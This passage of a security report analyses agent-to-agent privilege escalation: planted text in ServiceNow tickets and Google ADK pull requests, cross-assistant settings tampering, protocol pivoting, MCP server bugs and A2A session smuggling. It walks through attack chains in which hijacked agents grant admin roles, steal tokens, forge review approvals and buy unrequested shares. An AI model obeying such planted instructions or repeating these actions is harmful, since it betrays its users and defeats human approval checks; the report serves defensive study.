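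There is some justification for how ServiceNow decides whose permissions an agent uses. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes in a post on the company's site that an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the permissions of whoever invoked it. He says it can instead run as an "AI user" with its own roles, which is useful when it needs permissions that the invoker lacks. Amanda Grady, a ServiceNow vice president, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a fully autonomous agent needs "its own distinct identity" and its own permissions.

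An AI user, however, can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The dynamic user avoids this problem because the agent gets only the rights of the user who runs it, but an administrator who runs the agent is still exposed. Neither option limits the agent to the rights of the person who wrote the text it is reading.

The automatic teams and the discoverable flag are harder to defend, because customers can only change settings they know about, and AppOmni found that the grouping often happens without users realizing. Better documentation helps only the administrators who read it. ServiceNow could have shipped discovery switched off and let customers enable it for agents that need to cooperate, though the product would then do less on the first day. AppOmni has the better argument on this point, but it also has a commercial interest.

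### Human approval

AppOmni's main recommendation is to require user confirmation for any tool that sends email or can create, read, update or delete records. Each tool in Now Assist runs in either supervised mode, which waits for the user to confirm, or autonomous mode, which runs the tool as soon as the agent calls it. AppOmni writes that its attacks succeed only when tools run autonomously.

Requiring approval for every read would make a summarizing agent pointless. Requiring it only for changes and outgoing messages would still have interrupted every attack in AppOmni's November article, because copying the ticket, granting the role and emailing the records each required a change or an outgoing message.

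An administrator who had asked for a summary and then saw a request to edit a ticket might well have refused. But many agents edit tickets as part of their normal work, for example to fill in a category. Although the pause stops the agent until someone approves the edit, a person tired from approving such edits all day would have to notice that this one put text from a different ticket into the description.

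Approving edits takes more time as the volume of work grows. If a help desk handles 500 tickets a day, each needing one approved edit that takes 20 seconds to approve, somebody spends almost three hours a day confirming changes that are nearly all harmless. Cutting each approval to two seconds would save most of that time but probably remove most of the protection.

ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, wants a person to approve some high-stakes decisions before they take effect, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026). But Paul Fipps, who runs the company's global customer operations, said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check, as Burleigh reports in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (2026). Both can be right if companies reserve human approval for actions such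 as granting roles, where a mistake is serious and legitimate requests are few.

Customers can also undo the protection by accident. When one system property is turned on, an agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised. The property is off by default, and AppOmni advises leaving it off.

### Separate teams and monitoring

Dividing agents into small teams removes the connection that the ticket attack needed. The Orchestrator only has access to agents in the relevant team, so if that team has no record editor, a summarizing agent cannot recruit one to do the copying. This is a hard boundary, and unlike approval, it takes no user time once it is in place.

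Separating agents into teams does make discovery less useful, since discovery exists so that agents can help with tasks nobody planned for. Someone also has to decide which agents belong together and revisit that decision as the company adds more. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse whatever tools remain inside a team. The separation also has to be complete. Google's repository for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) had separate public and privileged bots, but the public bot could trigger the privileged one.

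In a 2025 internal test, ServiceNow's security staff persuaded an HR agent to change employees' salaries, Cross reports, citing an interview that Casey gave to another publication. The agent was meant for routine requests, but it had access to a function that could write to the salary database. With discovery on, removing that function from the HR agent only works if no other agent on the team has it, since the HR agent could otherwise ask that agent to make the change.

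Monitoring compares the original task with the tools that agents go on to use. A role assignment should stand out when the task was to summarize something, but a ticket edit may not when the task was to help with a ticket. A monitor strict enough to catch attacks like the copying will therefore also produce false alarms. If the monitor only sends an alert, staff may read it after the data has left.

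AppOmni sells such a monitor, AgentGuard, and promotes it in the same article that describes the attack. SecurityBrief covered the product launch and the research together. AppOmni's claims about how well monitoring works deserve caution because it has a product to sell and offers no measurements. There is less reason to doubt the rest of its advice, since customers can separate teams and supervise tools without buying anything from AppOmni.

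### An outsider who could approve the agent's requests

In January 2026 AppOmni published a more serious finding, which it named BodySnatcher. Someone with no ServiceNow account could impersonate any user whose email address they knew, and then run AI agents as that user.

The entry point was the Virtual Agent API, which passes messages from outside chat tools such as Slack to ServiceNow's chatbot. ServiceNow had added new connections to the API so that other companies' agents could reach Now Assist agents. It shipped these connections with the same secret credential for every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it anywhere. The software then identified the connecting user's ServiceNow account by email address alone, with no further login check.

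AppOmni considered these mistakes fairly minor by themselves. An attacker could have sent support staff a phishing message in a colleague's name, but could not have seen the reply. The AI agents made the mistakes critical. AppOmni found an internal routine that would run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even one the company had never deployed to a channel. Every customer had received the Record Management agent, which AppOmni describes in this second article as able to create records in any table. In the demonstration, AppOmni had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. AppOmni then reset that user's password and logged in.

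ServiceNow's A2A interface required callers to have an account, and AppOmni could not get around that. But the Virtual Agent API put requests into the same queue without an equivalent requirement, so the A2A requirement did not cover every route to the queue. Atlas's purchase button had the same limitation.

The demonstration also got past human approval. Record Management's creation tool was in supervised mode, so the agent stopped before creating the account and again before assigning the role. Each time, it asked the user in the conversation, who was the impersonator, to confirm. AppOmni could not see the questions because the agent's replies went to a different address, but it sent the approvals anyway and the agent proceeded.

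Approval therefore works only if the approver's identity is verified. Sending the approval prompt to the real administrator through a separate channel would have stopped the attack if the administrator had refused. Requiring multi-factor authentication before the platform links an outside caller to an account, as AppOmni recommends, would also have stopped it. This weakness does not apply to the ticket test, where the approver would have been the real administrator.

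A person wrote the requests in BodySnatcher, so strictly speaking it is not agent-to-agent escalation. It is relevant here because the faulty connections were meant to let outside agents in. A hostile agent could have sent the same messages, and Record Management could not have detected that they didn't come from the administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the Record Management agent. The company updated most of the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the new versions, according to The Hacker News (2026). The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also includes a January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation.

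Removing Record Management also took away the agent that did the copying in the ticket test. AppOmni points out that customers can still build equally powerful agents.

### What ServiceNow has changed since

ServiceNow has tightened its controls on who can start an agent and what permissions the agent then has, but its 2026 documentation doesn't indicate that it has changed how agents find each other.

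ServiceNow's reference page for its Australia release, which uses the product's new name, ServiceNow Otto, lists Azure OpenAI as the default model provider. AppOmni had named Azure OpenAI as a provider that supports discovery. The patch-by-patch highlights in ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list no change to automatic teams or to the discoverable flag. According to *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, from March 2026, a builder selects the chat assistants in which an agent "becomes discoverable". Publishing an agent still seems to make it discoverable, though builders can switch the flag off afterwards.

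Supervised mode also remains optional. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, describes it as a setting builders can choose when they create a tool. ServiceNow has removed a chart comparing autonomous and supervised tools from AI Control Tower, its monitoring console, according to *Changes to Zurich features and products*, so customers have one fewer way to see how often they use supervised mode.

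ServiceNow's biggest change to a default is its *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, from May 2026, under which nobody can run an agent that lacks its own access rule. ServiceNow writes that the relevant ACL types had previously allowed access by default, "expanding the platform attack surface". The new default applies only to new or freshly reset systems, so existing customers have to adopt it themselves. It would not have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to run both agents.

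Role masking, which ServiceNow made a required setting in December 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It restricts an agent to some of the invoking user's roles, so an agent working for an administrator need not have all of the administrator's powers. A suitable mask could have prevented the agent from granting the administrator role. It would have done less to protect the copied ticket, since an agent that handles IT incidents needs a role that can read and edit them. Chen explains that a mask on a workflow also applies to the workflow's agents and tools, but does not say whether a mask on one agent also restricts another agent that it recruits through discovery.

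ServiceNow has also added what it calls a kill switch for agents that the same records trigger repeatedly. At the default thresholds, it only issues a warning, and only when at least 25 different records show this pattern, so one planted ticket that an agent reads once would not set it off.

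## Google's ADK repository: a public bot that could set off a privileged one

In August 2026 the security company Pillar Security reported that a stranger could get one of Google's AI agents to start a more powerful one by submitting text to the public software project for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). ADK is a set of tools for building agents, and developers had downloaded the Python version more than 90 million times, according to Antipov. The second agent accepted instructions only from trusted accounts, but the first agent posted from one. In the ServiceNow test, by contrast, the platform's own search found the second agent.

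### Issues, pull requests and workflows

Google keeps the ADK's code, with a full history of changes, in google/adk-python, a public repository on the website GitHub. Anyone can open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, or a pull request to propose a specific change to the code. People discuss a pull request in comments until a maintainer merges it into the project or turns it down. Beside each comment, GitHub shows the writer's role, if they have one. An owner controls the repository, a member belongs to the organization that owns it, and a collaborator is someone the owners have given access.

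A workflow is a file of automated steps that GitHub runs on a temporary build machine when something happens in the repository, such as a new comment. To change anything on GitHub, a workflow needs an access token, which works like a password with limited permissions. GitHub gives each job a token that expires when the job ends. A workflow can instead use a personal access token, which lets it act as the token's owner for as long as the token remains valid.

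Some projects now run AI agents in their workflows to sort incoming issues or review code. These agents read what strangers write, and they work in repositories whose code many other people will install. In what security researchers call a supply chain attack, an attacker gets malicious code into a popular package and can then reach everyone who updates it.

Pillar had already shown in April 2026 that one public issue could compromise the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's AI assistant for the command line. LUPID's *Trust Issues was a privilege bug, not a prompt bug* (2026) reports that Pillar rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and that Google issued emergency releases on 24 April. The agent in that repository had access to secret credentials while it read strangers' text, so an attacker needed no second agent. The ADK repository had a similar agent, but strangers could not start it.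 *I'll Just Call You* (2026) describes how Lisichkin looked for something that could start it for him.

### The triage agent's account

The repository ran two tiers of agents. On the public tier, a triage agent read each new pull request. Its three tools let it fetch the pull request's details, add a label and post a comment. On the restricted tier, agents running on Google's Gemini model reviewed code or carried out written instructions. A trusted person started one by posting a comment that began with the agent's name, and the rest of the comment became the agent's prompt. A dispatching workflow checked the commenter's role before starting the agent.

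*security* (DevVaibhav07, 2026), a pull request proposing stricter rules for the repository's workflows, quotes the check, which admits owners, members and collaborators. This was a hard boundary because no wording could change a commenter's role. But the triage agent posted its comments with the personal access token of adk-bot, a user account that was a collaborator. Its comments therefore passed the check as a maintainer's would, whatever text had led the agent to write them.

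Anyone could see this on GitHub. When DevVaibhav07, who had no role in the project, submitted the proposal on 5 June, the triage agent replied the same day to ask for a license agreement and a testing plan. GitHub labeled the reply "Collaborator". The exchange was harmless, but it shows that an outsider's text could trigger a post from a trusted account. As Antipov points out, the workflow files were also public, so an attacker could have read them to work out how the agents were connected.

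The kind of token mattered as well as the role. To prevent endless loops, GitHub normally doesn't start new workflows in response to what a job does with its temporary token. But it treats a comment posted with a personal access token as the user's own, so that comment can start a workflow.

In the notation used earlier, the triage agent's own permissions, $P$, were three fairly harmless actions. The set of agents that would act on its request, $R$, included the Gemini agents, though nobody had listed them there. They were in $R$ because of the role attached to an account. That role does not appear in the triage agent's tool list or system prompt, so a reviewer who read only the agent's code would have found little to object to.

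### From a pull request to a stolen token

The first chain had four steps:

1. The attacker opens a pull request with planted instructions in its description.
2. The triage agent reads the description and, as adk-bot, posts a comment addressed to a Gemini agent.
3. The dispatching workflow sees a collaborator's comment and starts the Gemini agent, with the comment's text as its prompt.
4. The Gemini agent runs a command on the build machine that takes the job's temporary token and sends it to the attacker.

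At first the triage agent ignored Lisichkin's planted text and followed its system prompt's instruction to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once he presented the comment as a routine part of that work. Zenity's intent collision had worked on Atlas the same way. Lisichkin gives no success rate.

The fourth step should have been impossible, because Google intended the Gemini agents to use only the tools of the MCP server that connected them to GitHub. But when Lisichkin had the agent list its tools, the list included one for running commands on the machine. The settings file did not restrict the agent's built-in tools, so the agent could run any command.

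The stolen token could not change the project's code. It had two permissions, one for issues and one for pull requests, and Lisichkin first thought both were weak. He then learned from another researcher's article that the issues permission also allows editing what other people have written. The pull request permission allows submitting and dismissing reviews. With both, an attacker could rewrite a maintainer's comment, which would still appear under the maintainer's name, and could approve a change as github-actions, GitHub's automation account.

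Lisichkin built an attack scenario from these abilities, using two pull requests. The attacker first makes some honest contributions and becomes a familiar name. They then submit pull request A, which mixes a real fix with malicious code, such as a harmful dependency. A maintainer looks it over, labels it as needing review and assigns a colleague. At that point the attacker opens pull request B, which contains the planted instructions, and the hijacked Gemini agent changes the record of A:

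- It edits the first maintainer's comment into an approval that also asks for an automated check.
- It posts an acknowledgment and then an approving review from the automation account, reporting that Gemini found no problems.
- It withdraws the request for the colleague's review and replaces the label with one for approved changes.

The colleague who opens A would read that a fellow maintainer liked the code and that Gemini agreed, although both claims would be false. The colleague would still have to merge the code.

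### What ran on Google's repository and what ran in a replica

Lisichkin ran the chain in a project he set up himself, not against Google, and used a personal access token from one of his accounts in place of adk-bot's. But some steps in the chain are visible in Google's repository, because other people's ordinary use or testing left traces there.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
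| A stranger's submission starts a triage agent | Google's repository |
| Planted text can control what the triage agent posts | Google's repository, where another researcher had made it print a marker |
| adk-bot has the collaborator role | Google's repository |
| The automation account can approve changes | Google's repository, after a collaborator requested a Gemini review |
| The triage agent's comment starts a Gemini agent | Replica |
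| An attacker can forge the record of a review | Replica |
| A maintainer would merge the malicious code | Untested |

A replica can differ from the original in settings that outsiders cannot see. But Google accepted the report within a day, and in a later reply it described the token theft as demonstrated. Google did not dispute that the chain worked, only what its consequences were.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used it. But other people were probing the same agents, and Pillar sent Google a log of their injection attempts. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, overstates what happened by classing the case as an incident with actual harm.

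### The Antigravity workflows

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added another agent, built with its Antigravity software kit, to the repository. One new workflow used the agent to analyze issues and pull requests from outsiders. A second used it to write code that fixed an issue, but only after a trusted person had commented with a certain command. The analyzing agent also posted as adk-bot, so an attacker could plant text in an issue that got this agent to post the command, which would start the fixing agent. Lisichkin reported this second chain on 5 June, three days after the first.

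In the first chain, the triage agent had to copy the attacker's instructions into its comment. In the second, the comment needed only the standard command, because the fixing agent then fetched the issue itself, including its title, body and every comment. A filter that looked for suspicious wording in messages between the agents would have found only a command that maintainers used every day.

Google had limited the fixing agent to commands from two programs, Git and GitHub's own command-line tool. Lisichkin found several ways for an attacker to get past this filter and run any code on the build machine. Even without bypassing the filter, a hijacked agent could use the two permitted programs to act on GitHub as a collaborator, because they ran with adk-bot's token.

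Three credentials were available on the machine: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key, and the key to a service account (a Google Cloud account for software). Lisichkin made a video of the full chain, from a planted issue to the token's arrival at a server he controlled. He doesn't say whether he recorded it in a replica.

It is also unclear what a thief could have done with adk-bot's token. The workflow file declared permission to write to the repository's contents, but that declaration governs only the job's temporary token, and this workflow used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin thinks adk-bot's token was probably of an older type with broad categories of permission, but he could not confirm from public information which ones it had. His disclosure timeline calls the token "broadly scoped" without that caveat. Of the categories he considers likely, even the narrowest covers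 code in public repositories, by GitHub's definition. Whether a thief could have changed the ADK's main branch would then have depended on adk-bot's exact role and on any rules protecting the branch.

Google told Pillar that the service account's key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project used only for managing GitHub. That separation would have limited the damage. Pillar's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a different attack, which began with a public issue on Gemini CLI and ended with Editor access to a Google Cloud project, a role that allows changing or deleting most of the project's contents. Credentials in build workflows can give an attacker that much access, but there is no evidence that the ADK key did.

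The attacker may not have needed the fixing agent. According to Lisichkin, both workflows ran the same script, and the analyzing workflow also had adk-bot's token and Google Cloud credentials in its environment. Anyone who could run code through the analyzing agent could have taken those credentials directly. For that reason, the second chain is a weaker example of agent-to-agent escalation than the first, although it exposed more.

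### Does human review answer the finding?

Pillar confirmed on 2 July that Google had removed the workflows involved in the second chain. Google reported on 9 July that it had hardened the repository against the first chain, and on 21 July that it had fixed the second. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report but credited Lisichkin on its Honorable Mentions page. The reward panel explained that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change, since "PRs are not automatically merged after a bot review", and that Google does not reward supply chain reports that depend on social engineering. When Pillar published on 3 August, Google had not yet decided on a reward for the second report.

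Google is right that the first chain does not end in a merge. An attacker with the stolen token also could not hide any of the malicious code, so a maintainer who read every line of pull request A would have been as likely to find it as before. GitHub marks edited comments and keeps their earlier versions, so a suspicious maintainer could also discover the forgery.

But reviewers decide how closely to read partly from what others have already checked. The forged record was meant to make the last reviewer read less closely, so the attack targeted the same safeguard that Google cited in its defense. Even a careful reviewer can easily miss a harmful dependency. Nobody has tried the attack on maintainers who weren't expecting it, so how often it would have succeeded is unknown.

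Google made a stronger argument on 16 July, saying that before a public contribution reaches the codebase, staff import it into Google's internal systems with a tool called Copybara and review it there. Commit messages in the public repository carry Copybara labels, which fits this account. The stolen GitHub token would not work on those internal systems, so the attacker could not forge anything there. The protection is weaker if the internal reviewers rely on the public record of approval, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

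Google's answer to the risk of poisoned code is fairly good, at least in this repository. A project that merged changes automatically after a bot's approval, or that had no second review elsewhere, could not give the same answer. Human review also does not protect the credentials in the second chain, because someone who has copied a cloud key can use it at once, without asking a maintainer to merge anything. Google's protection there came from the limits on the key itself and the removal of the workflows.

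Lisichkin credits Google's existing safeguards with preventing a compromise and recommends that other projects keep verified human approval. He and Google disagree mainly about how serious a flaw is when one remaining person might catch it. The reward program's rule doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it only determines who gets paid.

### Giving the bot its own identity

Researchers quoted in dev.ua's *Google tools detect first-ever attack by one AI agent on another* argue that giving the triage agent a separate bot identity would have prevented most of the attack. If the agent had posted from a bot account that could label and comment but was not a collaborator, planted text could still have made it write the same comment to the Gemini agent. But the dispatching workflow would have checked the bot's role against its list, found no match and stopped. The Gemini agent would not have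 started, so there would have been no token to steal and no forged review. The same change would have kept the analyzing agent from starting the fixing agent.

Giving the triage agent a separate identity works even though it doesn't make the agent any harder to fool. The existing check was sound as long as a trusted person controlled each trusted account. Once a model that reads strangers' text can post from such an account, the check is only as strong as that model's resistance to planted instructions. The separate identity restores the condition Google assumed when it wrote the check. The triage agent loses little, because its assigned work did not include starting other agents.

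This protection would still have left the Google Cloud credentials in the analyzing workflow, where an attacker might have reached them directly. Somebody could also undo it later by adding the bot to the list of trusted accounts, perhaps to save maintainers a step.

Another gap is that the check covered who started a Gemini agent but not what the agent would read afterwards. A collaborator who asked for a Gemini review of a stranger's pull request would legitimately pass the check, and the agent would then read the stranger's text with access to the same tools and token. An attacker could plant instructions in a pull request and wait for a collaborator to request a review, much as the low-privileged user in the ServiceNow test waited for an administrator. Lisichkin does not report trying this. Restricting the agent's tools would have helped in that case, unlike giving the triage agent a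 new identity.

DevVaibhav07 instead proposed applying the dispatching workflow's role check to three public workflows as well, so that strangers' new issues and pull requests would no longer start an agent. That would close the most direct route, but strangers' submissions are the ones that most need sorting. Scheduled runs of the issue-sorting workflow would not change, so an agent could still read what strangers had written. The proposal was still awaiting review in mid-June.

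### Was it the first case?

Lisichkin calls the finding the "first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. He makes a weaker claim in *I'll just call you*, the abstract of his poster for the DEF CON security conference, where he describes the work as "one of the first documented" paths of this kind toward a supply chain compromise.

AppOmni had published its ServiceNow test nine months earlier, and there too, planted text led one agent to recruit a more capable one. One real difference is that Google had already deployed the vulnerable pair of agents on a live project, while AppOmni set up its own channel with ready-made agents. But Pillar ran the decisive step in a replica, so "production" applies to the flaw but not to its exploitation. AppOmni has priority on the broad claim to the first agent-to-agent exploitation, though the claim in the poster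 abstract is accurate.

Attackers were also active outside the laboratory before Pillar's first report. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, hackerbot-claw, an account that called itself an AI agent, opened 16 pull requests across nine repositories. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarizes a report by the software company Datadog, the account planted instructions in issues to manipulate an AI triage workflow in one of Datadog's repositories, and Datadog caught the attempt. If the account was an AI agent, as it claimed, then one agent attacked another on a live system but failed to gain use of its authority.

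An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, went further. The attacker got a malicious package published as an official update, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March. A blog post quoted there calls this a confused deputy, because developers had given Cline authority to act for them and the compromised version passed that authority to a separate agent they had never chosen. This was a real compromise, five months before Pillar's publication, but the second agent arrived through a tampered update, and Cline's model did not have to send it a request.

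## Chains across vendors: shared files and shared protocols

Google could repair the ADK chain by itself because it ran both agents and the workflow between them. When the agents come from different makers, as Atlas and Rufus did, no company controls the whole chain. Each maker can test its own product, but the harmful path also runs through software that someone else wrote, and often the customer connected the two.

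Each product also tends to rely on checks that another product was supposed to make. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, describes this for MCP in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The AI application relies on the server to keep each tool within its proper limits, and the server relies on the application to send only requests with vetted inputs. But a language model writes those requests, sometimes after reading a stranger's text, so the vetting may never have happened. Something can then go wrong even though both products worked as designed.

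### One coding assistant changes another's settings

Many developers use two coding assistants on the same project, for instance to have one review the other's work. A coding assistant is an agent that can read and write files and run commands. Its settings are also files, often stored in the project folder, and they control which commands it may run without asking and which MCP servers it connects to.

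The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used planted text to make GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switch off its own approval prompts by editing its settings. Makers responded by requiring the user's permission before an assistant changes its own settings. In September 2025 Rehberger showed on his blog what this left open, in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. An assistant could still change the settings of a different assistant:

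1. An attacker plants instructions in content that Copilot reads.
2. Copilot writes new settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They might add a malicious MCP server or allow more commands to run without approval.
3. The developer later opens Claude Code, which loads the settings and runs the attacker's code.
4. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings in return.

Copilot changes Claude Code's settings without sending it a message. The settings take effect when ordinary software loads them, so Claude Code's model may have nothing to judge. In the other cases, the receiving agent's model read a request and could in principle have refused it, which is at least a soft boundary. Rehberger also describes a variant in which the first assistant edits the plain-language instruction files that the second one reads. The second model could still ignore those instructions.

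Each vendor's fix covered only its own product. Copilot protected its own settings but treated Claude Code's as ordinary project files. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look at improvements. Microsoft's response is easier to understand from its own position, since the attacker's code runs in Anthropic's product. Anthropic could reply, about as reasonably, that Claude Code had loaded the settings it found.

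Rehberger's most practical suggestion is that assistants ask before writing to any hidden file or folder (one whose name starts with a dot). Many settings are stored there, so a vendor would not need to keep a list of every competitor's files. The rule would miss instruction files with ordinary names, such as AGENTS.md, and a developer setting up a project may approve changes without reading them.

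The second assistant's maker could also add a check. Claude Code, for example, could compare its settings with the last version the user approved and ask about any difference before loading them. This would work even if another company's product had made the change. But it would also interrupt developers whenever a colleague changed the shared settings for a good reason.

Rehberger provides a recorded demonstration but no success rate. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, agreed that running several assistants together brings back the vulnerability that makers had fixed. Six months later Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, reported that he had found the same technique independently and that it still worked as assistants got better at protecting themselves. He adds that an assistant's privileges depend on how and where someone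 launches it. A hijacked assistant confined to a sandbox, a restricted environment, could therefore gain much broader privileges by changing the settings of one that runs without such limits. Kaplan ran his experiments in March 2026, and current versions of these products may behave differently.

### Protocol pivoting

Agents from different makers also share protocols. In network security, pivoting means using one compromised machine to reach others. Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) applies the term to agents. It defines an attack in which someone gains access through one protocol, exploits the trust between components, and obtains an ability that only a different protocol provides. The preprint argues that the designers of MCP, A2A and similar standards each assumed their protocol would operate alone.

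The preprint names three chains. The table applies them to the retailer's agents from the start of this report.

| Chain | Misplaced trust | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| From MCP to A2A | An agent accepts a task because a trusted agent sent it | The mail agent reads a stranger's email through an MCP tool, then asks the billing agent for a refund over A2A |
| From A2A to MCP | An agent mistakes a hostile agent for a trusted one | An impostor posing as the records agent gets the outreach agent to send email through an MCP tool |
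| Prompt injection across protocols | A model gives text the same weight whichever protocol delivered it | Text in another agent's A2A reply affects which customer files the records agent later opens through MCP |

The preprint's abstract presents all three as scenarios and reports no tests of them. Mohiuddin's June draft describes a longer version with four steps. First, planted text reaches an agent that uses MCP. The agent then calls a tool against an internal service. Next, it delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Mohiuddin calls this "an area for further analysis". The draft's only tests are of a scanner that looks for known flaws in MCP servers, and Mohiuddin ran it only against servers built to contain those flaws.

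Protocol pivoting is therefore plausible but not yet demonstrated, though some news coverage presents it as an established capability. The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, translates as "AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust relationships."

The argument is plausible because its parts have appeared elsewhere. In AppOmni's ticket test, planted text led one agent to recruit another, and that step doesn't require both agents to come from the same vendor. In March, before Mohiuddin, Schneider (2026) argued in *AI agents as attack pivots* that agents connect otherwise isolated systems through the authority people delegate to them, so an attacker needs no new network path or stolen password.

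It is less clear how much the protocols contribute. The ADK chain ran through GitHub comments and the Atlas chain through a shopper's chat box, and neither needed MCP or A2A to pass the request between agents. In both, the second system could not tell whose wishes the message expressed. This can also happen when two agents use the same protocol.

Crossing between protocols could still make the problem worse. If an MCP tool labels text as coming from outside the company, the label helps only if the agent's software copies it into the A2A message and the receiving software reads it there. Neither software maker is clearly obliged to do this. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the point where a system converts between protocols a "translation boundary" and claims that no existing framework had examined its security. Researchers could test whether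 crossing protocols makes attacks succeed more often by running the same attack on two agents that share a protocol and on two that don't.

### Ordinary bugs in MCP servers

Mohiuddin has stronger evidence for a narrower finding about MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed the same type of flaw by October 2026, after Mohiuddin reported it. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

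The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address supplied from outside without checking where it leads. The server usually sits inside a company's network and can reach internal systems that an outsider cannot, which makes it another confused deputy.

In Google's case, the flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases and other services. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US vulnerability database, the toolbox ran some checks on user input but then followed redirects without limits. A redirect is a web server's reply that sends the client to another address. An attacker who could trigger one could send the toolbox to an internal address.

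Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 (high) and recorded no known exploitation. exploitDog's copy of the database entry, *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), shows a score of 6.1 on an older version of the scale. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Antipov reports that version 1.5.0 contains the fix. The toolbox now checks the IP address behind a hostname against lists of allowed and blocked ranges.

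Another flaw in the same toolbox affected a tool for fetching health records. The tool accepted a page address from the client without validating it, which could leak credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) rates the flaw at 8.4.

CVE-2026-97228, in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7, is much milder. Antipov rates its severity at 2.7 and describes it as a way to insert data into a query written in GraphQL, a common language for retrieving data. He doesn't mention a fix.

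All of these are ordinary software bugs. Anyone who could send requests to the server could exploit them with a few lines of conventional code, and programmers can fix them without changing a model. Akamai, a cloud security company, found an SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data across three other MCP servers, and it calls these common classes of vulnerability.

To exploit the bug, an attacker normally has to send the server a request directly. If an agent can call the server, a stranger can instead write text that gets the agent to send the request when it reads it. The bug also enlarges $P(a)$, the set of actions agent $a$ can take itself, because a tool described as querying one service can also reach others. This increases the effective authority of every agent that can call on $a$.

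In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes fit that prediction. JPMorgan's is the strongest evidence, because its developers had adapted a component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. They ended up with two tools that fetch content, and Stanciuc, following Mohiuddin's account, writes that only one checked addresses against an approved list.

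But web developers made this mistake long before MCP existed. To show that MCP makes it more likely, we would need to know how many servers Mohiuddin examined and have a comparable figure for ordinary web services. Without those figures, the five cases show that the flaw is widespread but not that the protocol causes it. They are also not evidence for protocol pivoting, because each flaw lies within a single server.

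The fixes show that a flaw is easier to repair when it belongs to one product. Google's flaw had a public number, a list of affected versions and a release that fixed it. The chain from Copilot to Claude Code spans two products, and Microsoft judged its half not serious enough to fix promptly.

### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025 Unit 42 studied what happens when an agent's partner is itself malicious, unlike the agents earlier in this section, which were honest but had been tricked. It built two agents that communicated over A2A. The financial assistant had access to a customer's portfolio and could buy shares. The research assistant, which Unit 42 designed to be hostile, gathered market news.

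The customer asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the job to the research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent further messages in the same exchange. Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. It did so in two demonstrations:

- In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions to clarify the task. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the customer's earlier conversation. Its log shows 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.
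- In the other, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the customer had never asked for.

The harmful request went in the opposite direction from the task. In A2A's terms, the financial assistant was the client, meaning the agent that asks for work. But the research assistant requested the share purchase and the financial assistant acted on that request, so the research assistant was the calling agent. A company that hires an outside agent for news would probably check what that agent can see, but it should also check how its own agent will respond to the outside agent's requests.

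A malicious agent in a conversation can read each reply, drop an approach that fails and build trust before asking for anything important, whereas a planted document, such as a malicious email, is fixed by the time the victim's agent reads it. A2A makes this kind of attack easier because its sessions keep track of earlier messages. Unit 42 contrasts A2A with MCP, whose servers generally handle each call separately and have no model behind them. However, an MCP tool can also have a model behind it.

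Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had seen no real attack of this kind. It gives no success rate, and for the purchase it assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools. The demonstrations are best read as proof that the attack is possible, but they do not measure how often a well-defended agent would fall for it. Unit 42's parent company sells products to prevent such attacks.

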